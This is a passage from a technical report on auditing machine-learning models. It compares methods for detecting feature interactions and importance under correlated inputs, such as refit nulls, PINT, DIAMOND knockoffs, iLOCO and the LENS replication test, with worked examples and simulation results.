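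In the ten-feature simulation, the new scores for the linear regression and the neural network almost matched the correct values, while those for the forest varied more. In the Boston data, the importance of ZN in the regression fell from about 220 to 0.72, and that of the crime rate from 95 to 0.65. A version that draws the new values as knockoffs (artificial copies with the same correlations, also used in significance testing) gave ZN an importance of 54. Both versions are supposed to preserve the correlations, so the gap between 0.72 and 54 suggests that at least one of them describes these data badly. The proof may not apply here, because it assumes that the features follow a Gaussian copula and nobody knows whether they do.

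These are scores for single features. For pairs, restricting the replacements can create a new error. Take a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, with standard normal inputs, and compute the Shapley interaction value so that $v(S)$ averages only over cases that match the known features. Knowing $x_2$ alone then gives an expected prediction of $rx_2$, and the interaction value is

$$\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big] - \big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] = [x_1 - rx_2] - [x_1 - 0] = -rx_2 .$$

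The pair gets a nonzero score even though the model has no interaction and doesn't use $x_2$. Averaging over all rows, as in the previous section, would give zero.

Oh's pair score avoids this error by taking the replacement values for both features from the same row, so additive effects cancel exactly. He also tested drawing those rows from cases similar to the one being explained, using the function $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4$ with a correlation of 0.8 between $x_1$ and $x_3$. With similar rows, the score ranked the true pair first for 79% of cases in a random forest and 84% in XGBoost. Oh reports that ordinary sampling was more accurate. Similar rows caused no errors on the true function. They probably change the inputs so little that irregularities in a fitted model outweigh the real interaction.

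### Small steps: accumulated local effects and SAILS

Another way to stay near the data is to average predictions only over real cases that have the chosen value of $x_1$, but this mixes the effect of $x_1$ with the effects of features correlated with it. If a model uses only $x_2$ and its prediction rises with $x_2$, the average prediction also rises with $x_1$, because cases with a high $x_1$ tend to have a high $x_2$. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid this problem by averaging changes in predictions. The auditor divides the range of $x_1$ into short intervals, then moves $x_1$ from the lower end to the upper end of the interval for each case in it, keeps the other features as observed, and records the change in the prediction. Because the intervals are short, every input stays close to a real case.

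*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) uses these small changes to search for interactions. If the model is $x_1^3 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$, its slope in $x_1$ is $3x_1^2 + 0.5x_2$. Within a short interval of $x_1$, $3x_1^2$ is nearly constant, so any remaining variation in the slope must come from the interaction with $x_2$. SAILS divides each change by the interval's width to get a slope, fits a smooth additive model of the slopes on the other features, and tests which of those features affect the slope. It then combines the p-values across intervals.

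Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on a known function of nine features in which $x_1$ interacted with five others. A noise feature, $x_7$, had a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$. Over 30 simulations with 1,000 cases each, SAILS reliably found the true partners and did not wrongly include $x_7$. Correlation caused more problems when SAILS was used to classify the shape of an interaction. For a true partner that also had a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$, one of the two shape measures could not be computed, because no single value of that partner occurred in every interval.

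Results for trained models are harder to judge because nobody knows which interactions a model has learned. SAILS often flagged every feature in a support vector machine, including the noise, but the machine may really have learned all those interactions. Heiß and colleagues also found that models with similar accuracy had learned interactions of clearly different shapes, as the calculation for $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ would suggest.

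The p-values are little help in deciding which interactions matter. Heiß and colleagues call them a heuristic, because a model's predictions contain no random noise for the test to compare against. In an XGBoost model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, they flagged interactions between solar radiation and every other feature, with p-values from $10^{-250}$ to $10^{-10}$. The plots are more informative. For the interaction with the hour of the day, SAILS draws the curves for strong radiation only during daytime, whereas a full partial-dependence surface would include strong radiation at midnight.

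Borgonovo and colleagues also built two importance scores from ALE. One gave values and rankings far from the correct ones. The other, based on average squared slopes, was equal for all five features with a coefficient of 1, including the two correlated ones. These equal scores don't correctly measure what each feature adds to the others, but they agree with the coefficients and so describe the model itself quite well.

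SAILS does not filter out interactions that a model learned in place of a curved effect of one feature. If the true outcome is $x_1^2$ and the model computes $x_1x_2$, the model's slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$. Even at a correlation of 0.9, $x_2$ varies with a standard deviation of 0.44 among cases with the same $x_1$. SAILS should therefore flag the pair, even though the true outcome contains no interaction.

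### Whether to query impossible inputs

Hooker and Mentch want auditors to stop using scores that require a trained model to extrapolate, and Borgonovo and colleagues agree. Their case is strong when the audit is about the data. For example, no observation supports a prediction for a pregnant man, and a different training method would have produced a different prediction. Much of a score that relies on such predictions therefore reflects how the model happened to be trained rather than the data.

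In an audit of the model itself, predictions for strange inputs do matter, because they are part of the function someone is going to use. Oh keeps ordinary sampling as his default because it describes how the model responds when a feature changes, but he recommends also reporting conditional results when features are strongly correlated. The two kinds of sampling can rank single features quite differently. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.47 to 0.58 for a forest trained on Californian house prices, and about 0.8 on medical insurance charges.

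For pairs, the gap can be much wider. Take a model that computes $x_1x_2$ from standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.9. If the auditor counts all combinations of the two features equally, the energy is about 1. If the auditor measures the average squared difference from the closest additive function over real cases, it is 0.02. Both numbers are correct. The larger one is a warning about how the model may treat unusual inputs, and the smaller one shows that the interaction hardly affects the people in the data.

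It seems sensible to distinguish impossible inputs from rare ones. A lender can ignore what its model predicts for an applicant whose years of employment exceed his age, if its software rejects such entries. An applicant with a high income and a very low credit limit is unusual but may still apply, and the model would then have to extrapolate. Restricted permutations rarely generate such an applicant, so an auditor who uses them would miss this extrapolation.

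An auditor who uses a partial-dependence surface can count the real cases in each cell and fit the closest additive table using those counts as weights. In the three-by-three table above, the two corners get no weight, $x_1$ fits the remaining cells exactly, and the interaction disappears. The auditor can then go through the empty cells with someone who knows the field, discard those that can't occur, and report the model's predictions for the others as untested. The auditor can't tell whether an interaction in those cells also holds in the world until someone collects cases there.

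## Null distributions for the interactions of a learned model

A trained model is deterministic, and if it is flexible, its partial-dependence surface is non-additive for nearly every pair of features. Averaging over a sample of rows adds a little random error, but a test against that error only checks for the presence of any interaction at all, and with enough rows it will almost always detect one.

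To get a more useful p-value, the auditor has to treat the training data as random and ask how high a pair's score would be if the model had been trained with the same method on data without interactions. This requires training data and new models, whereas the score itself can be computed from predictions alone.

### The refit null

Friedman and Popescu proposed a way to do this. It produces a refit null, a reference distribution that comes from retraining the model on artificial data without the effect in question. For a numerical outcome, the steps are:

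1. Fit an additive model $F_A$ to the training data. Friedman and Popescu use the same tree-based method as for the full model, but allow each tree only one split, so that no tree can combine two features.
2. Shuffle the residuals of this fit among the cases and add them back to its predictions, which gives artificial outcomes $\tilde y$.
3. Train the full model on the artificial outcomes $\tilde y$, with exactly the settings of the original.
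4. Compute the score of every pair in the new model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and compare each pair's original score with its scores in the refitted models.

Step 2 is ordinary residual permutation, or a parametric bootstrap for a yes-or-no outcome. Unlike in a test on a regression, the auditor retrains the whole model each time, as Cui and colleagues did for their gene networks.

Retraining matters because the training method may create interactions of its own. For example, the tree with three leaves learned an interaction from the additive outcome $2x_1 + x_2$. The additive fit recovers $2x_1 + x_2$, and every refitted tree has the same interaction as the original, so the p-value is 1 and the test correctly finds no evidence of an interaction in the data. Similarly, if the outcome is $x_1^2$ and the model tends to use $x_1x_2$ instead, the refitted models will tend to do so too,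 provided the additive fit has captured the curve.

Friedman and Popescu tested the method on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, 92 of them noise. The outcome contained a three-way interaction among $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, an interaction between $x_4$ and $x_5$, a strongly curved effect of $x_6$ and linear effects of $x_7$ and $x_8$. They subtracted the average score of ten refits from each original score and compared the difference with the standard deviation of the refit scores. This correctly identified the five interacting features and their partners. It showed no interaction for $x_6$, but the inputs were independent, so the curve could not have appeared as an interaction with a correlated feature.

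In the Boston Housing data, the number of rooms appeared to interact with air pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio. Ten refits are enough for a rough picture like this, but they can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

Even with more refits, the refit null has weaknesses, such as missing real interactions between correlated features. When a product and a sum of two curves fit the data about equally well, the test usually doesn't report an interaction. For example, if the outcome is $x_1x_2$ and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, additive curves explain 99% of its variance. The artificial data then look almost like the real data, so the test will rarely report the pair.

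Proxy pairs cause the opposite error. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, $x_3$ is a close copy of $x_2$, and the model has learned part of the interaction through $x_3$. The artificial data contain no interactions, so the refitted models have none to learn through $x_3$. The pair $x_1$ and $x_3$ will therefore score far above its null, and the auditor will report it. A small p-value means only that this score would be unusual if the whole outcome were additive, which does not establish that these two features interact.

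### PINT: shuffling the outcome and retraining

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* introduces PINT (permutation-based interaction detection), a simpler procedure that needs no additive fit. The auditor shuffles the outcomes themselves, retrains the model, computes the scores and repeats this 100 or 200 times.

PINT scores single features, not pairs. For each case, the auditor draws the curve of predictions as feature $j$ changes and subtracts the curve's mean. The score is the sum of squared distances between these centered curves and their average. Without interactions, the centered curves coincide and the score is zero. PINT flags the feature if its score in the original model exceeds the 95th percentile of its scores after shuffling. The auditor still has to find out which features a flagged feature interacts with. PINT also applies the 5% threshold to each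 feature separately, so an auditor of 50 features should expect up to 2.5 false flags on average, even if the null distribution is correct.

Shuffling the outcomes leaves the correlations among the inputs intact. PINT's developers considered shuffling feature $j$ instead, but that would break its correlations with the other inputs and require a separate set of refits for every feature.

Shuffling the outcomes also removes the main effects, so the null distribution leaves out any spurious interaction that the training method creates from them. In the original three-leaf tree, for example, raising $x_2$ changes the prediction by 2 on one side and by 0 on the other. A tree trained on 1,000 shuffled outcomes still makes two splits, but the averages separated by the second split typically differ by only 0.2 or 0.3. The original score is far above the null, so PINT would flag both features in nearly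 every sample, even though the data are additive. The same would happen with a model that uses $x_1x_2$ in place of $x_1^2$.

PINT's developers are aware that the null may be wrong. They call PINT a detection procedure and not a formal test, because shuffled data represent only one of the many ways in which interactions can be absent. For a feature without interactions, they prove that the false positive rate is at most $\alpha + \epsilon$, where

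$$\epsilon = \max_{t>0}\big[P(\text{score on real data} > t) - P(\text{score on shuffled data} > t)\big].$$

If shuffled data give scores at least as high as real data, $\epsilon$ is zero and the test is valid. The developers expect this in most cases, because a learner should pick up fewer spurious effects when there are real ones to learn. They add that $\epsilon$ can be positive when features depend strongly on one another and a spurious effect is easier to learn than the true one. For the three-leaf tree, $\epsilon$ is close to 1.

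There is a good reason for their optimism, which is noise. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3x_4$ plus noise with variance 1, and the features are independent and equal to $-1$ or $1$ with equal chance. The main effects have a variance of 2 and the interaction has a variance of 1. Whatever a method shuffles becomes noise in the artificial data:

| | Variance the model can learn | Variance of the noise |
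|---|---|---|
| Real data | 3 | 1 |
| Refit null | 2 | 2 |
| PINT | 0 | 4 |

A flexible model fits some of the noise, which creates chance interactions that are larger when there is more noise. PINT's null therefore overstates the interactions that noise creates and omits those that main effects create. Whether the test is too strict or too lenient depends on which error is larger. The refit null is also somewhat too noisy when other pairs interact.

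The training method can bias the comparison with the null scores. Boosted trees with early stopping, for example, stop growing when predictions for held-out cases no longer improve. On shuffled outcomes, this happens almost at once, so the null scores will be close to zero. The original model trained for longer and could pick up chance interactions, so PINT could flag far too many features.

In most of the published simulations, PINT was too strict. With four independent features and the outcome $\beta x_1x_2$ plus noise, it flagged each feature in about 5% of 1,000 runs when $\beta$ was zero. As $\beta$ grew, it almost always found $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the false positive rate for the other two features fell to zero.

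The simulations with correlated features bear more directly on curved effects. Here $x_3$ was $x_2$ plus a little noise, with a correlation of about 0.9, and again only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interacted. The false positive rate for $x_3$ never exceeded 5% when all the main effects were linear, but it did when the outcome was $x_1^2 + x_2^3 + e^{x_3} - \beta x_1x_2$. The rate was highest when the interaction was strong and the scores were based on partial dependence. At medium correlation, PINT made no errors with scores based on partial dependence or Shapley values.

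PINT's developers attribute the errors to erratic predictions outside the data. The simulations differed only in the shape of the main effects, so a null that leaves out the effects of curvature would also be expected to produce these errors. But curvature can't be the whole explanation, because the error rate also rose with $\beta$, which suggests that $x_3$ partly acted as a proxy for $x_2$. They built another example in which this happens, with $x_3$ almost equal to $e^{x_2}$ and an outcome of $\beta x_1e^{x_2}$ plus noise. In that example, $x_1x_3$ is easier for the model to learn, and PINT flags $x_3$ too often.

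The good results with straight lines may also overstate how well PINT works. The standard deviation of the noise in those simulations was at most a tenth of the signal's, so shuffling turned almost noiseless outcomes into pure noise and made the null unusually strict.

An overly strict null shows up in real data as well. For a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from ten features, PINT flagged the hour and whether the day was a working day, while the other eight features had p-values close to 1. With a correct null, the p-values of features without interactions would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the shuffled data must have produced more apparent interaction than the real data. PINT probably missed an interaction, because when the developers split the working days by temperature, one of the features with a p-value near 1, the remaining interaction effects on the curve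 for the hour fell by a further 15%.

### How many refits a p-value needs

Suppose the auditor has settled on a null and runs $B$ refits. The lowest possible p-value for a pair is $1/(B+1)$, however far its score lies above the refits. To keep $k$ out of $m$ pairs, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure at a level of 0.05 requires p-values of at most $0.05k/(m\,c_m)$, where $c_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. The auditor therefore needs

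$$B \ge \frac{m\,c_m}{0.05\,k} - 1 .$$

For 1,225 pairs, $c_m$ is 7.69. Gao and Sun work out that keeping three pairs takes about 63,000 refits. At seven seconds each, this would keep their graphics processor busy for five days. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure leaves out $c_m$:

| Pairs to keep out of 1,225 | Refits, Benjamini–Hochberg | Refits, Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,500 | 188,000 |
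| 3 | 8,200 | 63,000 |
| 25 | 980 | 7,500 |

These numbers are minimums, and they suffice only if no refit gives any of the chosen pairs a score as high as its original score.

Gao and Sun ran the refit null with 100 refits and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, and kept no pair in any of 440 runs. In most of those runs, no pair could have been kept. With 1,225 pairs, the threshold is at most 0.0065, which applies when every pair is kept, but the lowest p-value 100 refits can give is 0.0099. With 45 pairs, at least 40 would have needed that lowest p-value for any to be kept.

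The auditor can fit a normal distribution to the null scores and read smaller p-values from its tail, as Gao and Sun did, but the true tail may not be normal. It is safer to record the highest score among all pairs in each refit, as in the repaired version of SigJEff. Then 99 refits, or about 12 minutes of computation, are enough for a p-value of 0.01 that already accounts for searching over all pairs. The score should be the energy rather than $H^2$, because in almost any refit some nearly flat surface will have an $H^2$ close to 1. This comparison is strict for pairs whose own null scores are low, since the same few pairs with strong curved effects may produce the highest score in every refit.

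### Knockoff features as a control

DIAMOND, the method in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), avoids p-values by giving the model a set of fake features, called knockoffs, and measuring how strongly they appear to interact. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the original features contain.

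If income and credit limit have a correlation of 0.8, for instance, the knockoff of income must also have a correlation of 0.8 with credit limit. A shuffled copy of income would have none. To build knockoffs, the auditor needs a good model of the joint distribution of the inputs.

DIAMOND trains one model on both the originals and the knockoffs and scores pairs of inputs. With 30 features, the model has 60 inputs, which form 435 pairs of originals and 1,335 pairs with at least one knockoff. Interactions that involve a knockoff can't be real, so the number that score high indicates how many of the high-scoring original pairs are false. The auditor lowers the cutoff until the estimated false discovery rate reaches the chosen limit.

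The comparison is fair only if an original pair without an interaction scores like a pair that includes a knockoff. Chen and colleagues found that the usual scores don't meet this requirement because they also reflect main effects, which original features have and knockoffs don't. They therefore first remove the main effects and each feature's own bias from the scores, a step they call distillation. Without it, DIAMOND did not control the false discovery rate.

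With distillation, the method kept the false discovery rate within the 20% limit for every type of model tested on the ten functions from the Neural Interaction Detection paper. Two alternatives that applied the Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli procedures to permutation p-values exceeded the limit.

Chen and colleagues also report that the rate stayed under control with invalid knockoffs, which they made by shuffling each feature separately. But they say only that the features were drawn at random from a uniform distribution. If the draws were independent, the shuffled copies were valid knockoffs, and the hard case of correlated inputs with invalid knockoffs remains untested.

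It is harder to establish which interactions are real in real data. Chen and colleagues applied DIAMOND to 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit fly embryos, with 36 features that describe which proteins bind to the DNA and how it is packaged. A list of well-established interactions included three of the top five pairs for a neural network and all five for a transformer.

The DIAMOND paper explains several of the remaining pairs as transitive, meaning that both proteins interact with a third, as Twist and Zeste do. It counts such pairs as genuine non-additive interactions but acknowledges that DIAMOND can't tell them from direct ones. This standard is generous, since most well-studied proteins probably share some partner. In an audit, a transitive pair might well be a proxy pair.

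### Leaving out one feature or both

Another way to avoid a null distribution is to put a confidence interval around the score. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, build their score from prediction errors. Let $\Delta_j$ be the increase in error when the auditor retrains the model without feature $j$, and $\Delta_{jk}$ the increase without both $j$ and $k$. Then

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k - \Delta_{jk} .$$

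For the product $x_1x_2$ with independent inputs of $-1$ or $1$, removing either feature makes the outcome unpredictable and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1. Removing both also raises it to 1, so the score is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. For the sum $x_1 + x_2$, the score is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$.

Correlation changes this, because each feature can partly replace the other when only one is missing. Little and colleagues point out that two important, strongly correlated features get a clearly negative score. They see this as a bonus, with positive scores indicating interactions and negative ones indicating correlated features that both matter. A calculation for standard normal inputs and perfectly trained models shows a difficulty:

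| Correlation of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Score for $x_1 + x_2$ | Score for $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | $-1.5$ | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | $-3.42$ | $-1.43$ |

At a correlation of $r$, the score of the product is $2(1-r^2) - (1+r^2)$, which is negative once $r$ exceeds 0.58. An auditor who looks for positive scores will then miss an outcome that consists only of the interaction.

iLOCO-Split, one of the method's two versions, trains the models on one part of the data and computes the contrast for each case in the other part. It then averages these values and uses a normal approximation to get the interval. With 50 features, this requires training 1,276 models: one with all features, 50 that each leave out one feature, and 1,225 that each leave out a pair.

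Little and colleagues prove that, with enough test cases, the interval has its stated coverage if the cases are independent and extreme contrasts are not too common. That coverage is for the contrast between the four models the auditor trained. Separately trained models always differ a little, so the true contrast is rarely exactly zero, and with enough test cases the interval will exclude zero even for pairs that don't interact. As with the partial-dependence surface, more rows make the estimate of a fixed quantity more precise but don't show that the quantity would recur after training on new data.

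iLOCO-MP instead trains many small models on random subsets of the cases and features, much as LAMPS does. To predict without $j$ and $k$, it averages the models that contain neither, so it needs no further training. Its guarantee requires that the small models' predictions don't differ without limit, that each model sees only a small part of the cases, and that the number of models is large. The result describes this ensemble, not the model the auditor set out to examine.

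In simulations with 500 cases and ten independent features, Little and colleagues measured how often each method ranked the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ first out of 45. When the pair interacted, both versions of iLOCO ranked it first more often than earlier scores did. When it did not interact, iLOCO-MP was the least likely to rank it first. An auditor who reports every pair whose interval lies above zero would also want to know how many of those pairs are false, which the next section compares.

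### What access each test needs

None of these methods works with predictions alone. All of them need training data with recorded outcomes and the means to train new models:

| Method | Models to train for 50 features | Result applies to | Hypothesis or quantity tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit null | One additive model and $B$ full models | The original model's scores | The outcome is a sum of single-feature effects |
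| PINT | $B$ full models | The original model's scores | The outcome is unrelated to every feature |
| DIAMOND | One model with 100 inputs, plus a method for generating knockoffs | A new model with knockoffs | The outcome does not depend on the interaction once the true ones are known |
| iLOCO-Split | 1,276 models | The newly trained models | The losses from leaving out each feature add up to the loss from leaving out both |
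| iLOCO-MP | One ensemble of thousands of small models | The ensemble | The same as for iLOCO-Split |

The refit null and PINT also require the original training procedure, including settings such as tree depth and early stopping. An auditor who has the data but has to guess the settings would compare the original model with models trained differently. For example, if the refitted models use deeper trees than the original, they can contain more spurious interactions, which would make the null too strict.

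An outside auditor who can only request predictions, like the one in Liu and Yang's main runs, can rank the pairs but can't use any of these tests to tell which scores are higher than chance would produce. The developer could run the refits and give the auditor the resulting models, or query access to them, without disclosing any training data.

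## Testing whether a second model learns the same pair

A refit null requires many models to estimate how high a score can get when there are no interactions. Training one more model on separate data and checking whether it learns the same pattern takes less computation. Gao and Sun's LENS test uses this idea. It trains two models, regardless of the number of features, and computes everything else from their predictions.

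LENS has five steps:

1. Split the data into three equal parts, for discovery, confirmation and evaluation.
2. Train a model on the discovery part. For every pair, compute the residual table and its strength $a$, the square root of the energy.
3. Fix these tables and the thresholds. Then train another model on the confirmation part, using the same training method.
4. For every pair, compute the confirmation model's residual table over the rows of the evaluation part, and measure how much of the discovery table it reproduces.
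5. Test whether the reproduced amount is above the threshold, and correct the p-values for all pairs with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.

The measure in step 4 is the replication ratio

$$\theta = \frac{\langle r_D, r_C\rangle}{\langle r_D, r_D\rangle},$$

where $r_D$ and $r_C$ are the residual tables of the discovery and confirmation models, and the angle brackets stand for the weighted average of the cell-by-cell products. Take the small table from the start of the report, in which one cell is 40 above its additive value, as the discovery model's surface. Here are two possible confirmation models. Only the residuals for $x_2 = 1$ are shown, because those for $x_2 = 0$ are the same with opposite signs:

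| | Discovery model | Confirmation model raises the same cell by 24 | Confirmation model raises the top cell by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | $-6.7$ | $-4$ | 13.3 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | $-6.7$ | $-4$ | $-6.7$ |
| $x_1 = 3$ | 13.3 | 8 | $-6.7$ |
| Replication ratio $\theta$ | | 0.6 | $-0.5$ |

The interaction in the last column is exactly as strong as the one in the discovery model, but it is a different interaction, and the ratio is negative. It would have counted as a successful replication in a comparison of strengths alone.

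Multiplying the ratio by the pair's strength gives the reproduced strength, $\theta a$. To stay on the list, a pair needs a reproduced strength significantly above all three of these thresholds:

- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the discovery model;
- a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs (their root mean square);
- 2% of the standard deviation of the discovery model's predictions.

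### Why replication needs a minimum strength

Suppose that a training method, averaged over many samples, produces the residual table $\rho$ for some pair, and that each model's table differs from $\rho$ by a chance error $e$. Models trained on separate data have independent errors, so with equal sample sizes

$$E\langle r_D, r_C\rangle = \|\rho\|^2, \qquad E\langle r_D, r_D\rangle = \|\rho\|^2 + E\|e\|^2 .$$

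On average, the errors drop out of the comparison between the two models, but $\rho$ remains, and it can be nonzero even if the data contain no interaction. For example, if the true outcome is $2x_1 + bx_2$, the three-leaf tree has the residual table $(b/2)x_1x_2$ in every sample. The replication ratio is therefore 1 whether $b$ is 1 or one millionth, and a rule based only on the ratio would always keep the pair.

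The 2% threshold only removes interactions that are too weak to matter, and doesn't separate real interactions from those the training method creates. The tree's predictions have a standard deviation of about 2, so the threshold is about 0.04. With $b = 0.05$ the interaction has a strength of 0.025, and LENS drops it. With $b = 1$ the strength is 0.5, and LENS keeps the pair although the data are additive.

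In simulated additive data with 50 features, LENS without the 2% threshold returned an average of 17 false pairs from boosted trees (XGBoost) and 403 from a neural network. These pairs typically reproduced about 0.1% of the spread of the predictions, compared with 24% for the true pairs in a similar simulation with interactions. The other two thresholds did not help, because they compare each pair with itself or with the other pairs, and all the pairs here were weak.

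Comparing the patterns is just as necessary. When Gao and Sun kept every pair that was strong enough in the discovery model, they got about three false pairs in every additive XGBoost run. When they required each pair to be strong enough in both models but didn't compare the tables, they still got false pairs in every run.

The choice of 2% matters much more than the significance level. Gao and Sun chose it using three pilot runs. At 1%, LENS returned a false pair in a third of the additive runs with XGBoost and in 45% with the neural network. Changing the significance level from 0.01 to 0.2 changed none of the lists in the simulations, because with thousands of evaluation rows the average ratio is precise enough to put nearly every pair clearly above or below its threshold.

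That precision can mislead an auditor, because the p-value is calculated with both models fixed and doesn't include the chance that they learned the same pattern from noise. With twelve values per feature, a residual table can vary in many ways, so a close match by accident is unlikely. But the table for two yes-or-no features has only one free number. If all values are equally common, the table is always $r, -r, -r, r$, so two chance interactions have either the same pattern or the opposite one. If the two models' values of $r$ are independent draws from the same normal distribution around zero, the confirmation model reproduces at least a quarter of the discovery pattern 42% of the time, and only the minimum strength can keep such a pair off the list. Gao and Sun's simulated features were all continuous, so their results don't cover this case. An auditor of a model with mostly yes-or-no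 inputs should train more than one confirmation model, each on its own data.

### LENS against knockoffs, refits and leaving features out

Gao and Sun compared LENS with tests from the previous section and with FAST, which ranks pairs and uses the loss on validation data to decide how many to add to an additive model. Each simulated dataset had 20,000 cases, and there were 20 datasets per setting:

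- The additive data had the outcome $\sin x_7 + 0.5x_8^2 + 0.5x_9$ plus noise.
- Another additive design had main effects in three features, and noisy copies of two of them with a correlation of 0.9.
- The sparse data added three interactions, $1.5x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + 0.75x_5x_6$, to the first additive outcome.
- The benchmark consisted of the ten functions from the Neural Interaction Detection paper.

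The table gives averages for 50 features, or 30 in the benchmark. Power is the share of true pairs that a method returns. In the additive data, every returned pair is false, so those columns give the share of runs that returned at least one pair.

| Method | Model | Additive | Additive with copies | Sparse: FDP | Sparse: power | Benchmark: FDP | Benchmark: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
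| LENS | XGBoost | 10% | 5% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| LENS | Neural network | 0% | 15% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| DIAMOND (knockoffs) | XGBoost | 90% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND (knockoffs) | Neural network | 65% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| $H^2$ with a refit null | XGBoost | 100% | 100% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| iLOCO-Split | XGBoost | 45% | 15% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
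| iLOCO-MP | Small trees | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| FAST | Additive trees | 30% | 60% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

On the sparse data, LENS with XGBoost returned exactly the three true pairs in 19 of 20 runs and one extra pair in the other.

DIAMOND's target is a false discovery rate of at most 20%. It met that target on the benchmark's ten functions, as it had when its developers, Chen and colleagues, tested it on them. On the additive data, however, its rate with XGBoost was 90%, and both features had main effects in nearly all of the false pairs. Gao and Sun explain that the model spread a little of the curved effects over the pair, and that the knockoffs could not match this because they carry no signal. DIAMOND's distillation step is supposed to prevent this problem.

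On the sparse data, the refit null returned 74 pairs on average, and iLOCO-Split returned 399. Most of the refit null's false pairs joined two irrelevant features with nearly flat surfaces, which $H^2$ usually handles poorly. A refit null that uses the highest energy in each refit should handle such pairs much better, but Gao and Sun did not try one.

iLOCO-Split's long lists come from small differences between the models it trains. Little and colleagues had checked the coverage of their intervals for one pair without an interaction, in 50 simulated datasets, and that check can't reveal how many false pairs end up on a complete list. One of the strongest interactions they report from a dataset of car ratings, using iLOCO-MP, is between having four doors and having five or more. No car has both, so the data cannot show how the two act together.

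LENS missed more than a third of the true pairs in the benchmark, but most of the pairs it missed were very weak. Of the 104 true pairs, 40 had a strength below 2% of the function's standard deviation, mainly because the benchmark splits every interaction of three or more features into pairs. LENS found 91% of the other 64 with XGBoost and all of them with the neural network, while DIAMOND found fewer than half.

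The comparison favours LENS because it was the only method with a minimum strength for the pairs it returned. Without that threshold, LENS also returned false pairs in every additive run with 30 or more features. Some of its advantage would probably disappear if the other methods ignored equally weak pairs. Gao and Sun also designed the additive and sparse data themselves.

The comparisons by Little and colleagues, DIAMOND's developers and Oh don't include LENS, but Oh's results are relevant to the 2% threshold. He trained models on 3,000 cases from an additive function of eight features and recorded the highest pair score in each prediction. Depending on the scoring method, this maximum averaged 4% to 7% of the output's standard deviation for random forests, 4% to 5% for XGBoost and 1% to 2% for a neural network. Scores for single predictions are noisier than averaged surfaces, so his numbers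 aren't directly comparable with Gao and Sun's. Still, they suggest that spurious interactions in tree models are often too large for a 2% threshold alone to remove.

### Correlated copies

Another of Gao and Sun's simulations contained a single interaction, $x_1x_2$, along with small main effects. It also contained $x_3$, a noisy copy of $x_1$, and $x_4$, a noisy copy of $x_2$, each with a correlation of 0.9. Three proxy pairs could therefore appear: $x_1$ with $x_4$, $x_3$ with $x_2$, and $x_3$ with $x_4$. These are the results for 50 features:

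| Method | Model | Average length of the list | Runs with the true pair | Average FDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | XGBoost | 3.0 | 100% | 0.67 |
| LENS | Neural network | 1.1 | 100% | 0.03 |
| DIAMOND | XGBoost | 2.0 | 55% | 0.35 |
| DIAMOND | Neural network | 0.6 | 20% | 0.12 |
| $H^2$ with a refit null | XGBoost | 87.4 | 100% | 0.99 |
| iLOCO-Split | XGBoost | 181.6 | 85% | 0.99 |
| FAST | Additive trees | 8.9 | 100% | 0.48 |

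With XGBoost, LENS returned the true pair together with two proxy pairs in 19 of 20 runs. With the neural network, it returned the true pair alone in 56 of the 60 runs with 10, 30 or 50 features. Many of DIAMOND's lists were empty, and an empty list counts as zero FDP, which makes DIAMOND's FDP look better than that of LENS with XGBoost. Judging from the list lengths, roughly 70% of all the pairs DIAMOND returned here were false.

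The proxy pairs come from the way the trees grow. After a split on $x_1$, a split on $x_4$ is nearly as good as one on $x_2$, so some of the thousand trees will split on $x_4$ instead. Suppose the finished model computes $0.875x_1x_2 + 0.125x_1x_4$. The proxy pair then has a seventh of the true pair's strength, which is about what Gao and Sun measured. Using the copy adds 0.003 to the mean squared error, while the noise in the outcome contributes 0.0625, so training hardly penalises it.

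When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ is held fixed, raising $x_4$ from $-1$ to 1 raises the prediction by 0.25 but leaves the expected outcome unchanged, because $x_4$ has no effect on it. The model therefore contains an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_4$ that is not in the data. A confirmation model trained with the same method on other cases will use the copy in the same way, so the proxy pair replicates.

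The proxy pair therefore belongs in an audit of the model but not in a study of the data. For single features, a model that spreads its reliance over correlated inputs can even help. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues found that one kind of Shapley value recovered more of the truly relevant genes from such a model than from one that used few features.

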